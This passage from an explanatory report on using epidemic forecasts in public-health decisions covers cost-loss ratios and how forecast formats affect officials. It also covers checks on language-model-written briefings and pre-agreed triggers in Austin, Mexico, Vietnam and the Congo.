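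All of these methods depend on C and L, which nobody knows exactly. Gerlee and colleagues accept that an exact ratio for a severe influenza season is impossible to find. The costs include advertising, vaccine doses and staff time, which an agency can estimate. The losses include hospital bills, missed work and damage to people's health, and putting a price on health is contentious. The costs and benefits can also fall on different people. Patients whose operations a hospital postpones bear part of the cost of preparing, while other patients benefit.

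Some agencies are starting to work on the estimates. California's health department added health economics to its modelling programme in 2025, according to the Center for Health Security's *June Summer Series 2026* (2026). Officials who don't estimate the ratio still act on an implied one. Someone who prepares when the chance of a surge is 30% but not when it is 20% is behaving as if C/L were between the two. Stating the ratio at least lets other people challenge it, and it is a necessary step towards agreeing on a trigger in advance.

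The standard reply to this objection is to calculate a forecast's value over a range of cost-loss ratios. *Probabilistic seasonal dengue forecasting in Vietnam* did this because its team had no figures for the costs or losses. The team compared using the forecasting system with never taking preventive action and with taking it every month. They treated the result as a first screening to find the areas where a full economic study would be most worthwhile.

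People who disagree about the ratio can still agree to use a forecast if all their estimates fall within the range where it has positive value. In the worked example, that range is 0.024 to 0.47, so an official who thinks the ratio is 0.1 and a finance director who thinks it is 0.3 can both support using the forecast. If their estimates are 0.3 and 0.6, they have to settle whether the ratio is below 0.47.

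Averaging a forecast's value over the whole range of ratios is less useful than looking at the curve. Gerlee and colleagues report averages for ratios from 0.05 to 0.95 because they had no agreed narrower range, and large negative values at low ratios pulled most models' averages below zero. An official whose ratio is certainly above 0.3 can ignore those values. Blomster adds that averaging over every possible ratio gives a result closely related to the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probabilities. Such an average has little connection to a particular decision.

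Gerding and colleagues point out that some uses of forecasts, such as deciding how to keep the public informed about an outbreak, may be essentially impossible to express as a numerical loss. Many real decisions also have more than two options. A curve of values also cannot settle whether it is fair for surgical patients to wait so that influenza patients can have beds.

Where the ratio is merely uncertain, the curve can also help forecasters choose what to improve. Suppose the hospital group in the worked example thinks C/L could be as high as 0.6. Raising the share of surges that the forecast catches from 80% to 90% would lift the upper limit of the useful range from 0.47 to only 0.50. Cutting false alarms from 10% of ordinary weeks to 5% would lift it to 0.64, enough to cover 0.6. For an expensive action like this one, the forecasters should work on false alarms first.

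## Presenting a forecast to officials

An official needs a probability to apply the cost-loss rule, but forecasts often arrive in some other form. Among people who worked on COVID-19 policy, 48% had received forecasts as graphs, 40% through interactive dashboards and 39% as scientific papers, according to *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers*. The same forecast can be described as "about 1,200 admissions" or "a one-in-five chance of running out of beds", but only the second sounds like a reason to prepare.

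### What officials say they use and need

The same global study gives the widest view of what officials wanted from forecasts during the pandemic. Its team surveyed 143 people from 46 countries and interviewed 13, of whom 11 had dealt with forecasts. Respondents had used forecasts for six kinds of policy question:

- restrictions such as lockdowns, and their effects
- herd immunity and reopening
- economic impact
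- allocation of healthcare resources
- vaccination strategy
- the likely size and course of the epidemic

Early in the pandemic, officials wanted to know how large the epidemic would be and whether restrictions would work. As cases climbed, they asked about the peak and the demand for care, and later about the consequences of lifting restrictions.

Officials most often received the projected impact of interventions and the epidemic peak, followed by prevalence (62%), the share of people infected at a given time. The reproduction number (how many people each infected person infects on average) was common in richer countries and rare in low-income ones. Modellers seldom communicated the doubling time (how long cases take to double), which may be a missed opportunity. Hadley, Rich and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 people in 13 countries and jurisdictions for *Visual preferences for communicating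 modelling*. Interviewees in Uganda and the United Kingdom said that officials understood doubling times more easily than reproduction numbers. "Cases will double in ten days" needs no explanation, whereas a reader has to remember that a reproduction number above one means growth.

Respondents to the global survey in every income group wanted more policy briefs and graphs, and fewer scientific papers, than they got. Dashboards were common but not especially popular. Some local officials liked them, but they were rarely used in senior meetings, and an interviewee in Malawi said that people lacked the time and digital skills to use them. Preferences in East Africa look similar. *Development of a climate-sensitive disease forecasting tool in the Horn of Africa* reports how 63 informants in Ethiopia, Kenya, Somalia and Uganda wanted data displayed. They mentioned summaries and charts 25 times,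 maps 12 times and dashboards 5 times.

Respondents in richer and poorer countries differed most clearly over uncertainty. In high-income countries, 72% (18 of 25) said that an explicit presentation of uncertainty gave them confidence in a forecast, as did 83% in upper-middle-income countries (10 of 12). The share was 34% in lower-middle-income countries (12 of 35) and 23% in low-income countries (3 of 13). These groups are small, and even in a random sample, 3 out of 13 would be compatible with a true share from about 8% to 50%.

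The gap also doesn't show that officials in poorer countries are better off without ranges. Modellers there communicated uncertainty much less often, so some respondents may have had little chance to find it useful. About a quarter of respondents in lower-middle-income countries said they did not understand the modelling methods, compared with 3% in high-income countries. Officials might respond better to a range if it came with a plain explanation.

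Personal trust mattered across income groups. Knowing the modellers' earlier work was the most common reason for confidence in high-, lower-middle- and low-income countries, at 76%, 63% and 62% respectively. Talking directly with the modellers also ranked high. Some interviewees described people resisting models that foreign groups had produced without consulting anyone locally. A forecast is therefore likely to have more influence if its modeller attends the weekly meeting than if an agency emails a well-designed chart to officials it doesn't know.

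Three interviews, each with one person, show how different the needs can be. Iceland had no modellers in its health administration and relied on a university team, whose curves helped justify a rapid expansion of intensive care. Its daily counts were so small that they fluctuated sharply, which made it hard to apply models from larger countries. In Malawi, forecasts guided the location of treatment centres and support for vendors and truck drivers during lockdowns, and they were useful because they identified particular townships. In Madagascar, officials used daily forecasts to move ambulances and manage patient flow, and one official blamed late data for the forecasting problems.

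Local detail was also a concern in the United States. Crouch, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Public Health Capacity for Infectious Disease Modeling*, interviewed 23 staff of three state and six local health departments in Montana, Utah and Washington. Small counties have too few cases for a reliable model of their own, but a model that pools enough counties to be reliable no longer describes any one of them. Privacy rules make this worse by requiring departments to remove details such as age and ethnicity when there are fewer than 11 cases.

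Staffing is another limit. A state informatics specialist said some county health departments amount to half of one nurse's time. Interviewees also wanted scenario models to leave out measures they had no power to take, such as mask rules in places that prohibit them. Some distrusted forecasts altogether, and one state employee thought this was justified because COVID-19 forecasts were "still not very good".

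The UK Health Security Agency worked with the managers who run hospital services to choose what to forecast for the winter of 2024–25, according to *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*.

Broader surveys have found that most respondents expect forecasting to be useful. Finnegan reports that around 80% of respondents in a survey of European health services thought platforms such as RespiCast were likely to inform national decisions, but gives no sample size. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* cites a US survey in which 45 of 50 states and territories said that predictive modelling would be useful in the next emergency. Both surveys measured expected usefulness, and it is easier to say that forecasts would be useful than to report using them.

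*Assessing the Use of Influenza Forecasts and Epidemiological Modeling* (Doms, Kramer and Shaman, 2018) reports a 2015 survey of 39 US public-health practitioners that included questions about actual use. Of the 39, 46% used models in their work and 64% knew that influenza forecasts existed. Only seven said that they or their colleagues had accessed Columbia University's forecasts, and two of the seven had used them in decisions. One of the two said the forecasts had changed public communication and preparations at a healthcare facility.

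By 2019 the CDC was putting influenza forecasts into weekly summaries for its leaders and discussing them with states in monthly calls. But Lutz, Huynh and colleagues acknowledged in *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health* (2019) that there were no quantifiable data on how recipients used the forecasts.

Surveys and interviews like these show what some officials want, but they are weak evidence of how often forecasts change decisions. The global survey recruited partly through modelling networks and a modelling conference, and Crouch and colleagues interviewed only people who had used a model or forecast. Both groups are probably more interested in forecasts than the average official. Few politicians took part. Answers about the pandemic also depend on memories up to five years old.

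People also mean different things by "use", from glancing at a chart to changing a plan. Doms and colleagues found another reason for caution. Thirteen of the 14 respondents who named Google Flu Trends as a data source answered after the service had gone offline.

### One forecast in six formats

Suppose a region's hospitals can admit 1,500 respiratory patients a week. A forecast for a week later this month has a median of 1,200 admissions and a 90% range of 760 to 1,900, with a 5% chance of fewer admissions and a 5% chance of more. The range extends further above the median than below it, but 1,900 ÷ 1,200 and 1,200 ÷ 760 are both about 1.58. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of admissions follows a bell curve, fits this pattern.

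The chance of exceeding capacity takes two steps to calculate. In a bell curve, a 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side, so on the logarithmic scale:

Standard deviation = ln(1.58) ÷ 1.645 ≈ 0.28

Distance from the median to capacity = ln(1,500 ÷ 1,200) ÷ 0.28 ≈ 0.80 standard deviations

If the forecast follows a bell curve, the chance of more than 1,500 admissions is 21%, or about one in five. With a hub forecast, an analyst can estimate this chance from the quantiles without assuming any curve. Here the 0.75 quantile would be about 1,450 admissions and the 0.80 quantile about 1,520. The capacity of 1,500 lies between them, so the chance of exceeding it is between 20% and 25%.

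The table shows the same forecast in six formats.

| Format | What the official sees | What the official cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Single number | About 1,200 admissions | That admissions could well exceed 1,500 |
| Range | 760 to 1,900 | Which values are likelier, and the chance of exceeding 1,500 |
| Fan chart | Nested bands: 990–1,450 (50%), 840–1,715 (80%) and 760–1,900 (90%) | The chance of exceeding 1,500, except by estimating it from the bands |
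| Several lines | Eight possible paths, typically one or two of them above 1,500 | The exact chance, and sometimes any sign of danger |
| Risk category | "Medium risk" | The number of admissions, and how close the forecast is to the next category |
| Chance of exceeding capacity | About one in five | How far above 1,500 admissions might go |

### What experiments and experience show about each format

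Many of the modelling teams that Hadley and colleagues heard from had stopped showing a median because officials fixed on the exact value. A French team gave only lower and higher estimates. South Korean modellers instead switched to a single best-estimate curve for the Omicron wave, because charts with several estimates during the Delta wave had left officials asking whether the epidemic was going up or down.

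An experiment helps to explain both reactions. *Striking a Balance* (2024) tested chart designs on 695 members of the US public and then on 389 more. The charts showed real COVID-19 hub forecasts of deaths but did not name the disease. Each participant saw one design and clicked on the chart to mark the most likely number of deaths in four weeks, then the highest and lowest possible numbers.

People who saw only an average line made best guesses about as accurately as people who saw every model's line, but they marked ranges about 43% narrower. The odds that their ranges contained the true outcome were less than a fifth as high. A single number can be enough for a reader who wants to know the most likely outcome, but it leaves readers badly unprepared for other outcomes. In the hospital example, an official who hears "1,200" might reasonably assume that 300 spare places are plenty.

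Ranges solve this problem but can be too wide to seem useful. Advisers in New Zealand called charts with enormous ranges "crayon diagrams", because someone could have drawn them with a crayon. Decision-makers in Hong Kong and mainland China found wide ranges confusing and asked what the estimates meant for policy.

In the example, the 50% range runs from 990 to 1,450, which is entirely below capacity. A chart showing only that range would look reassuring even though there is a one-in-five chance of a shortage.

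*Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions* (Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 2,549 people in California and New York in late 2020. Participants rated COVID-19 risks on a seven-point scale, looked at one of 34 charts of deaths for at least 90 seconds, and then rated the risks again. In October, when weekly deaths in California were falling, a chart of weekly deaths with a 50% range lowered the ratings by an estimated 0.22 points. In December, when deaths there were rising, charts with a 50% range raised the ratings by 0.26 points. Whether a narrow range reassures people may therefore depend on the recent trend in deaths.

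The choice of vertical axis had a larger effect in October. Charts of total deaths to date raised perceived risk by an estimated 0.34 points, while charts of weekly deaths had little effect. A running total can never fall, so it can look alarming even as an epidemic fades. The weekly count is also the relevant one for planning beds.

Some design choices matter less. Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases*, found that switching between a linear and a logarithmic scale did not change citizens' support for confinement.

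A fan chart contains more information than a single range, but readers have to work out the probability themselves. *Enhancing Uncertainty Communication in Time Series Predictions* (Karagappa, Kaur Betz and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people do this. First, 94 people from varied backgrounds saw five designs and estimated how likely the outcome was to fall within a given range. A design that used only coloured markers did worst. Then 31 people from local health authorities, medicine and neuroscience saw three designs, including the overlapping bands of a fan chart.

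In about a third of the tasks, this more specialised group said they lacked the information to make an estimate. They wanted help turning a band into a likelihood and wanted to know how accurate the model had been. People with weaker numerical skills made larger and more variable errors. None of the three designs was clearly best.

Of the experiments, this is the closest to a test on officials, but its participants also included other professionals, and none had to make a decision. Even so, a fairly clear practical lesson is that if the chance of exceeding capacity matters, the forecaster should calculate it and print it beside the chart. Karagappa and colleagues also suggest letting readers drag two lines across a chart to see the probability of an outcome between them, which would suit an analyst better than a minister with little time.

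The bands of a fan chart covering several weeks also don't show the chance of exceeding capacity at least once in that period. With a 21% chance of exceeding capacity in each of four weeks, the chance of doing so at least once is 21% if either all four weeks exceed it or none do, and 61% if the weeks are independent. The actual chance falls somewhere in between.

Individual lines can show this, because each one follows a possible epidemic from week to week. New Zealand's modellers settled on 10 to 15 lines, chosen more or less at random from within the forecast's range. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* reports that adding a few such lines to the Australian team's charts helped stop readers from mistaking the edges of the range for predicted paths.

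However, a small random sample can mislead. With eight lines from the example forecast, there is a 15% chance that none exceeds 1,500 in the week in question. With 15 lines, the chance drops to 3%. Forecasters can avoid the problem by checking that the share of lines above capacity roughly matches the calculated probability.

When a chart shows lines from different models, each line is usually one model's central estimate, so the spread between the lines shows how much the models' estimates differ but leaves out the uncertainty within each model. Eight models could all have medians between 1,050 and 1,350, well below capacity, even though each forecast includes a real chance of a shortage.

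*Striking a Balance* tested a way to show fewer forecasts on crowded charts. A program sorted the models into eight clusters by their final values and showed one model from each, so that unusual forecasts stayed visible. Compared with people who saw every model, the best guesses of those who saw eight were 16% closer to the truth in the first experiment and 11% closer in the second. In both experiments, they were also about 9 points less surprised by the outcome on a 100-point scale.

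The evidence for improved accuracy is tentative because the improvement was barely statistically significant in the second experiment. The researchers also classed only one of the five sets of forecasts as matching the outcome, which favours a design that keeps unusual forecasts visible. In an ordinary week, giving an outlier as much space as a cluster of 20 similar models could exaggerate its importance. Padilla and colleagues found that showing six model lines increased perceived risk by 0.41 points in December 2020, compared with 0.19 to 0.26 for the other designs. Their questions had no correct answers, so the larger increase could reflect either a better understanding of the risk or an overreaction.

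Risk categories suit the way officials often talk. The Icelandic official in the global study said that decision-makers wanted to know whether things would be "twice as bad, half as bad, or about the same". But a small change in circumstances can change the category. If "medium" starts at a 20% chance of exceeding capacity, the example forecast is medium risk. If the hospitals found room for 20 more patients, the chance would fall to just under 20% and the risk would become "low".

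Forecasters can also say in words how far officials should trust a forecast. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* tested statements of the forecaster's confidence alongside quantile dotplots, which show a forecast as a set of dots, each representing an equally likely outcome. In the hospital example, about four of 20 dots would lie above 1,500. Participants decided more cautiously when the forecaster was less sure. When they had no information about the forecaster's confidence, they took more risk than was optimal. Some participants made the same choice whatever they saw.

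For an official with a yes-or-no decision, the most direct information is the chance that demand will exceed capacity. Interviewees in the global study said forecasts had the most impact when they showed whether an important threshold would be crossed. Some modelling teams drew a horizontal line on their charts to mark the number of intensive-care beds. Australia's modellers drew theirs at the intensive-care occupancy of an earlier Omicron wave and added a table with the probability of exceeding it.

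This format leaves out the size of the shortage. If admissions exceed 1,500 in the example, they will be about 270 over on average. Another forecast, with a median of 1,400 and a 90% range of 1,215 to 1,613, would also give a 21% chance of exceeding capacity, but any shortage would probably be much smaller. The probability will also be wrong if the capacity figure is wrong, and too low if the forecast's ranges are too narrow, as RespiCast's tended to be.

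A sensible briefing would therefore combine formats. For the example, it could show a fan chart with a line at 1,500 and this text:

> Hospitals will probably admit about 1,200 patients that week, but there is about a one-in-five chance of more than 1,500, which is the most they can take. If that happens, they will be about 270 places short on average. There is a one-in-twenty chance of more than 1,900 admissions.

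Officials often have to pass a forecast on, and Hadley and colleagues stress that its message must stay intact when people who aren't modellers repeat it. Their interviewees also recommended keeping the same format and colours each week, using the same vertical scale for charts that readers will compare, and greying out recent data that are still incomplete. Canadian officials at first found it hard to believe curves that ran off the top of the chart. The country's public-health agency later showed an earlier projection again with the new data drawn over it, which let readers check the projection for themselves.

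This advice is reasonable but largely untested. Of the 27 people Hadley and colleagues interviewed, 15 were modellers, so some of the reported preferences are modellers' impressions of what worked. The Australian team produced 152 weekly reports but lacked the capacity to formally assess how readers interpreted them. *Visualizing epidemiological models for policy* (Hadley, Holliman and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier work looked at which features policymakers said they found helpful, and proposes measuring how quickly and accurately people read a chart.

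An agency could run a small version of this test by showing half its staff one design and the other half another, then asking everyone for the most likely number of admissions, the chance of exceeding capacity and what they would do. These answers would show whether staff had understood the forecast, unlike answers about which chart they preferred.

### Briefings written by language models

A language model can turn a table of quantiles into a paragraph in seconds. It can also translate the text or write separate versions for a minister, a hospital manager and the public. This could help meet the demand for more policy briefs and fewer papers, especially in departments with almost no staff. *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers* describes AI summaries as promising but does not study them. EpiGuard, the outbreak-detection system described earlier, already uses a language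 model to write its reports, but an agency would still need to know how often they misstate the underlying analysis.

Some errors are easy to miss because every number is correct. Suppose a model summarises the example forecast like this:

> Admissions are expected to reach 1,200 and could go as high as 1,900. Hospitals can take 1,500, so they should be able to cope. The increase reflects low vaccination rates.

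All three numbers come from the source, so a program that only compared numbers would pass the paragraph. But the paragraph has three serious faults. It presents 1,900 as a maximum, although there is a 5% chance of more. It presents a one-in-five chance of a shortage as reassuring. It also gives a cause that the forecast does not contain.

The safest approach is to give the language model as little as possible to get wrong:

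1. Ordinary software calculates every figure from the forecast file, including the chance of exceeding capacity, and inserts it into fixed sentences. The language model writes only the text around them.
2. A second program checks each number, date, place and unit in the finished text against the file. It also checks that the briefing uses the latest version of the forecast.
3. A person who understands the forecast reads the text beside the source and looks for claims that the program cannot check, such as causes, effects of interventions, words like "up to" and "will", and anything important that is missing.
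4. A colleague who has not seen the forecast reads the briefing and writes down the likeliest outcome, the range and the chance of exceeding capacity. If the answers don't match the source, the text needs rewriting even if every sentence is true.

The agency can leave out the language model if the fixed sentences already contain everything the official needs, as in the three-sentence briefing above. The model is more useful when the briefing has to combine the forecast with other material, such as staffing reports or news of a new variant, though each addition needs its own source to be checked against.

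Before using such a system, an agency should test it on past forecasts and count the errors, because results from another model, set of instructions or type of document may not apply. The test should include difficult cases, such as a falling forecast, a region with missing data and recent counts that were later revised. Reviewers should record omissions as well as false statements, and count separately the errors that could change a decision.

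The test also needs to be large enough to detect infrequent errors. If reviewers find no serious errors in 50 briefings, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. At that rate, an agency that sends one briefing a week for 30 weeks each winter would send nearly two with serious errors unless its checks caught them. If reviewers find no serious errors in 300 briefings, the limit falls to about 1%. A new version of the language model or a change to its instructions can alter the error rate, so the agency should repeat the test after either.

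## Agreeing in advance what a forecast will trigger

An official can read a clear briefing, accept that the risk is serious and still put off the decision until it is too late to act. A trigger is meant to prevent this. It is a forecast value, or sometimes a surveillance value, at which officials have agreed in advance to take or consider a specific action. Setting a trigger lets them argue about costs and risks before the outbreak, when they have time.

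### The parts of a trigger

Take the region from the previous section whose hospitals can admit 1,500 respiratory patients a week, and suppose that preparing for a surge costs a fifth of what an unprepared surge would cost. A complete trigger might read:

> If Wednesday's forecast gives a chance of 20% or more that admissions will exceed 1,500 in the week after next, the region's operations director orders hospitals by noon on Friday to postpone non-urgent surgery. A reserve of $200,000 covers the cost. Hospitals resume non-urgent surgery once the chance has been below 10% in two forecasts in a row. This rule lapses on 31 May unless the director renews it.

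If the rule named no director, everyone could wait for someone else to give the order. Without the reserve, the order would have to wait for a budget request. The gap between 20% and 10% stops hospitals from cancelling and restarting surgery every time the forecast moves by a point or two.

The choice of indicator is mostly a trade between time and certainty. Alcayna, Kellerhaus and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating anticipatory action in disease outbreak preparedness and response*, compare four options for humanitarian agencies:

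| Indicator | Lead time | Certainty of an outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Reported cases | Days | High |
| Forecast of extreme weather | 3–10 days | Depends on how closely the weather and the disease are linked |
| Risk factors such as displacement and crowding, then reported cases | Potentially weeks | Increases once cases appear |
| Outbreak forecast | Weeks to months | Depends on the model |

A trigger based on an outbreak forecast needs two thresholds. The outbreak threshold defines the event, such as more cases than in 75% of past Junes. The decision threshold is how likely the forecast must say that event is before someone acts. Agencies set the decision threshold using expert judgement, national guidelines or statistics.

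One common statistical method sets the trigger at the probability that gives the largest gap between the share of outbreaks detected and the share of quiet periods that set off an alarm. This implicitly assumes how bad a missed outbreak is compared with a false alarm. If outbreaks occur in 5% of weeks, there are 19 quiet weeks for every outbreak week, so the method treats one missed outbreak as exactly as bad as 19 false alarms. An agency that knows roughly what its action costs should use the cost-loss ratio instead.

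### Automatic action or a meeting

Some triggers release money or start an action without further approval, while others only require people to meet. Automatic triggers suit actions that are cheap, reversible or useless if late, such as testing more patients or moving supplies. A meeting makes more sense before closing schools, because the people attending may know things the indicator doesn't include.

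Meetings use up lead time, though. A compromise is for the action to go ahead at a fixed hour unless a named person cancels it in writing and gives a reason. This leaves room for human judgement, but the action goes ahead even if nobody makes a decision.

The three systems below differ in what they trigger. In Austin, Texas, crossing a threshold called for a change in the city's restrictions. In Mexico, an alarm reminds district staff to follow a national protocol. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a rise in cholera cases releases money automatically.

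### Austin's staged alerts

*Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) describes the system that guided COVID-19 policy in Austin from May 2020. Its indicator was the seven-day average of daily new COVID-19 admissions to the area's hospitals. The designers preferred admissions to case counts, which changed with the availability of tests, and to deaths, which came weeks too late.

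The trigger used observed data, but a model of the epidemic set the thresholds. The designers simulated a year of the epidemic 300 times and looked for thresholds that would keep intensive-care demand within capacity in at least 95% of the simulations. Among those, they chose the thresholds with the lowest social cost, on the assumption that a day in each stage cost ten times as much as a day in the stage below. With 331 intensive-care beds, this gave:

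| Stage | Average daily admissions | Example measures in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | Below 10 | Advice on masks and distancing |
| Yellow | 10–20 | Mask mandate, partial limits on indoor dining |
| Orange | 20–120 | No indoor dining, no medium or large gatherings |
| Red | Above 120 | Shelter-in-place order |

The same thresholds applied on the way down, but each stage had to last at least 14 days. The designers also ran other rules through their model of Austin:

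| Rule | Chance of exceeding intensive-care capacity | Median days in red |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions, four stages | 2.7% | 14 |
| Admissions, red and yellow only | 1.7% | 65 |
| Share of intensive-care beds occupied, as in France | 38% | 39 |
| New cases per 100,000 people, as a Harvard institute proposed | 0% | 42 |

The French rule did worse than Austin's four-stage rule on both counts, probably because intensive-care beds fill up late in a surge. However, the comparison gave Austin's rule an advantage, because its designers tuned it to the same model they used for the test.

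In October 2020, Austin's hospitals cut their estimate of intensive-care capacity from 331 beds to 200 because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. The designers reran the model and concluded that the orange and red thresholds had to be lowered. Austin entered red on 23 December under the revised thresholds. Intensive-care use peaked just below 200 on 12 January, and the city returned to orange on 9 February. If it had kept the thresholds based on 331 beds, it would have entered red later and probably run out of intensive-care beds.

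Austin spent 48 days in red. The median in the simulations was 14, although those assumed the larger capacity.

By 22 March 2021, Austin's county had reported 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 residents, compared with 161 in Texas as a whole and 120 to 162 in the counties of Houston, Dallas and San Antonio. Yang and colleagues also report that Austin's hospital region spent the fewest days under state-ordered restrictions that winter of the 22 in Texas. These figures are encouraging, but they come from the system's designers, and nobody knows how Austin would have done without the system. Cities also differ in their residents' age, income and willingness to follow rules.

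An admissions trigger could also set off an unnecessary lockdown. *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, which describes an earlier two-stage design for Austin, warns that this could happen if there are outbreaks in high-risk groups such as nursing-home residents.

### Dengue alarms in Mexico

The Early Warning and Response System (EWARS) for dengue comes from a tropical-disease programme at the World Health Organization (WHO) and its partner countries. *Forecasting and Early Warning Systems for Dengue Outbreaks* distinguishes it from another WHO system with the same initials, which is for humanitarian emergencies. Unlike Austin's system, the dengue system uses predictions to trigger action.

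*Early warning and response system for dengue outbreaks* (Sanchez Tejeda, Benitez Valladares and colleagues, 2023) describes how Mexico's system works. For each district and week, the software uses data from past years to calculate the normal range of dengue cases, and any number above that range counts as an outbreak. A model then uses temperature, rainfall, humidity, recent cases and mosquito eggs found in traps to estimate the probability of an outbreak in the coming weeks. If the probability exceeds a cut-off chosen for that district, the software issues an alarm.

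The response depends on how long the alarms last:

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| Two alarms in a row | Inform authorities and hospitals, update maps and inventories, start mosquito control in places with a history of high transmission |
| Three alarms in a row | Convene emergency committees, mobilise the public, spray around known cases |
| More than three outbreak weeks in a row | Carry out the full contingency plan |

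Benitez-Valladares, Kroeger and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of the Early Warning and Response System (EWARS) for dengue outbreaks*, studied what happened in 20 high-risk districts in 2017. Eleven had alarms, and only two of those later had outbreaks. The other nine had done much more mosquito control, while the two with outbreaks had responded late. Benitez-Valladares and colleagues conclude that responding promptly to the alarms helped prevent outbreaks.

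The data do not really support that conclusion. In the nine districts without outbreaks, larval control (treating or removing the water where mosquitoes breed) reached an average of 4.9% of households a week before the alarm and 4.5% after it. In the two outbreak districts, it reached 0.3% both before and after. The large difference existed before anyone received an alarm, so it reflects routine mosquito control more than the warning system. Monterrey also had low coverage, at 0.9% before the alarm and 0.7% after, but no outbreak.

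Each of the nine alarms without an outbreak could be a success or a false alarm. Benitez-Valladares and colleagues count an alarm as correct if an outbreak would have followed without intervention, but nobody can observe that in a single district. They acknowledge that measuring the system's effect would take randomised trials.

Tests on past data gave better results. Sanchez Tejeda and colleagues cite a study of dengue and Zika in Mexico and Colombia in which EWARS detected 97% of outbreaks and 68% of its alarms were correct. Alarms came six to eight weeks before the outbreak. In the 2017 study, a response usually came about two weeks after an alarm, which would leave four to six weeks for mosquito control to work.

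Mexico decided in 2018 to build EWARS into its national surveillance. A change of government and then COVID-19 delayed the work, but by 2023 the system was publishing weekly predictions for 137 priority municipalities. More than 17 countries were using, introducing or trying it. Laos trained national and provincial staff in December 2025 to link EWARS forecasts to actions defined in advance, according to WHO's *Strengthening national and subnational capacity for dengue preparedness through EWARS* (2025).

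### Why most alarms are false when outbreaks are rare

Suppose outbreaks occur in 5% of weeks, and a system detects 80% of them and raises no alarm in 90% of weeks without an outbreak. Over 1,000 weeks, it would raise 40 correct alarms in the 50 outbreak weeks and 95 false alarms in the other 950, so 70% of its alarms would be false.

The system's accuracy is the same in every row of this table. Only the frequency of outbreaks changes.

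| Weeks with an outbreak | Correct alarms per 1,000 weeks | False alarms per 1,000 weeks | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 33% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 53% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 70% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 93% |

As in the earlier hospital example, detecting more outbreaks helps much less than cutting false alarms. If outbreaks occur in 5% of weeks, 66% of alarms would still be false even if the system caught every outbreak. Raising the share of quiet weeks without an alarm from 90% to about 96% would reduce false alarms to half of all alarms.

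This also means that a published success rate may not carry over to another place. *AI-based prediction of dengue incidence using climatic, environmental, and socio-demographic factors* describes a machine-learning system that detected 82% of high-risk months and correctly raised no alarm in 76% of the others. Of its alarms, 69% were correct. But the study counted any month above the 75th percentile of past cases as high-risk, and its figures imply that about 39% of the months tested were high-risk. If only 5% had been high-risk, a system with the same detection and false-alarm rates would have been correct in about 15% of its alarms.

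Vietnam provides the best recent evidence from live use. In *Performance evaluation of an operational dengue forecasting system (D-MOSS) in Vietnam*, Campbell, Colón-González and colleagues (2026) assessed a system that has issued monthly forecasts for all 63 provinces since 2019. They tested forecasts from April and May 2020 on four decisions, such as how to allocate the year's budget. With the alarm threshold set at a probability of 50%, the April forecasts detected 63–78% of the events, but only 17–41% of the alarms were correct.

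When Campbell and colleagues lowered the outbreak threshold to the 75th percentile for the budget decision, the share of correct alarms rose to 86%, mainly because more months then counted as outbreaks. They suggest low probability cut-offs for budgeting, where some false alarms are acceptable, and higher ones for targeted control.

A system can be useful even when a high share of its alarms are false. In the 5% example, an alarm still justifies any action with a cost-loss ratio below 0.3.

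### Repeated false alarms and two-stage triggers

After three false alarms in a row, officials may wait for confirmation before responding to the next alarm, or send fewer staff. False alarms can also use up a fixed reserve. If a fund can pay for four responses and 70% of alarms are false, on average nearly three of the four will go to outbreaks that never come.

How quickly false alarms erode trust is unknown. The evaluations in Mexico and Vietnam did not measure whether earlier false alarms weakened later responses. An agency can check this itself by recording the time from each alarm to the first action and seeing whether it grows. It can also tell staff before the season that it expects about seven in ten alarms to be false, so that they don't take a false alarm as a sign that the system has failed.

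Waiting for a second alarm, as Mexico does, removes many false alarms. If errors in successive weeks were independent, requiring two alarms in a row would cut false alarms in the 5% example from 95 to about 10 per 1,000 weeks, and only 23% of the remaining alarms would be false. However, officials would lose a week of lead time, and detection would fall from 80% to 64%.

In practice, forecast errors are rarely independent. If a warm, wet month causes a false alarm this week, it will probably cause another next week. If half of the false alarms and 90% of the correct ones repeated, 57% of two-week alarms would still be false. A second stage works best when it uses different information, such as laboratory tests or mosquito counts, instead of the same model a week later. In Vietnam, waiting from April to May for a new forecast helped only slightly, and for two of the four decisions it produced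 more false alarms.

The stages should also trigger different actions. The first alarm can start inexpensive work that is useful even if no outbreak follows, and the second can start the costly measures. *Meteorological drivers and short-term prediction of dengue fever in a tropical region* recommends this for Hainan, a Chinese province where imported cases usually start local transmission. It advises that an alert there should prompt checks and preparation, but should not by itself trigger resource-intensive control.

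### Money agreed in advance for cholera

Humanitarian agencies use the term "anticipatory action" for funding that is agreed in advance and released when a forecast meets the trigger. Without such an agreement, money can arrive late. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) reviewed its past cholera grants and found that it had often paid out at the peak of an epidemic. In Nigeria in 2021, for example, it released $6 million after cases had passed 85,000.

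*Cholera and the Case for Anticipatory Action*, by Katch, describes the scheme in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Katch works for OCHA, the UN humanitarian office that coordinates it. The head of OCHA approved up to $3 million in advance, and any of three events could release money:

- an unusual number of suspected cases or deaths over three weeks in a health zone where cholera is endemic
- a shock such as a flood or mass displacement in an endemic province that prompts a CERF grant
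- an unusual rise in cases or deaths where cholera is not normally present

CERF made the first release in January 2023, sending $750,000 to UNICEF and WHO, whose plans were ready, for North Kivu. Teams responded to 85% of suspected cases within 24 hours and 93% within 48 hours, and they disinfected more than 24,500 homes in 21 days. The death rate among cases in the target zones fell to 0.27%, well below the 1% that health agencies consider acceptable. After a second release that summer, in Tanganyika province, cases fell below the epidemic threshold in all five target zones.

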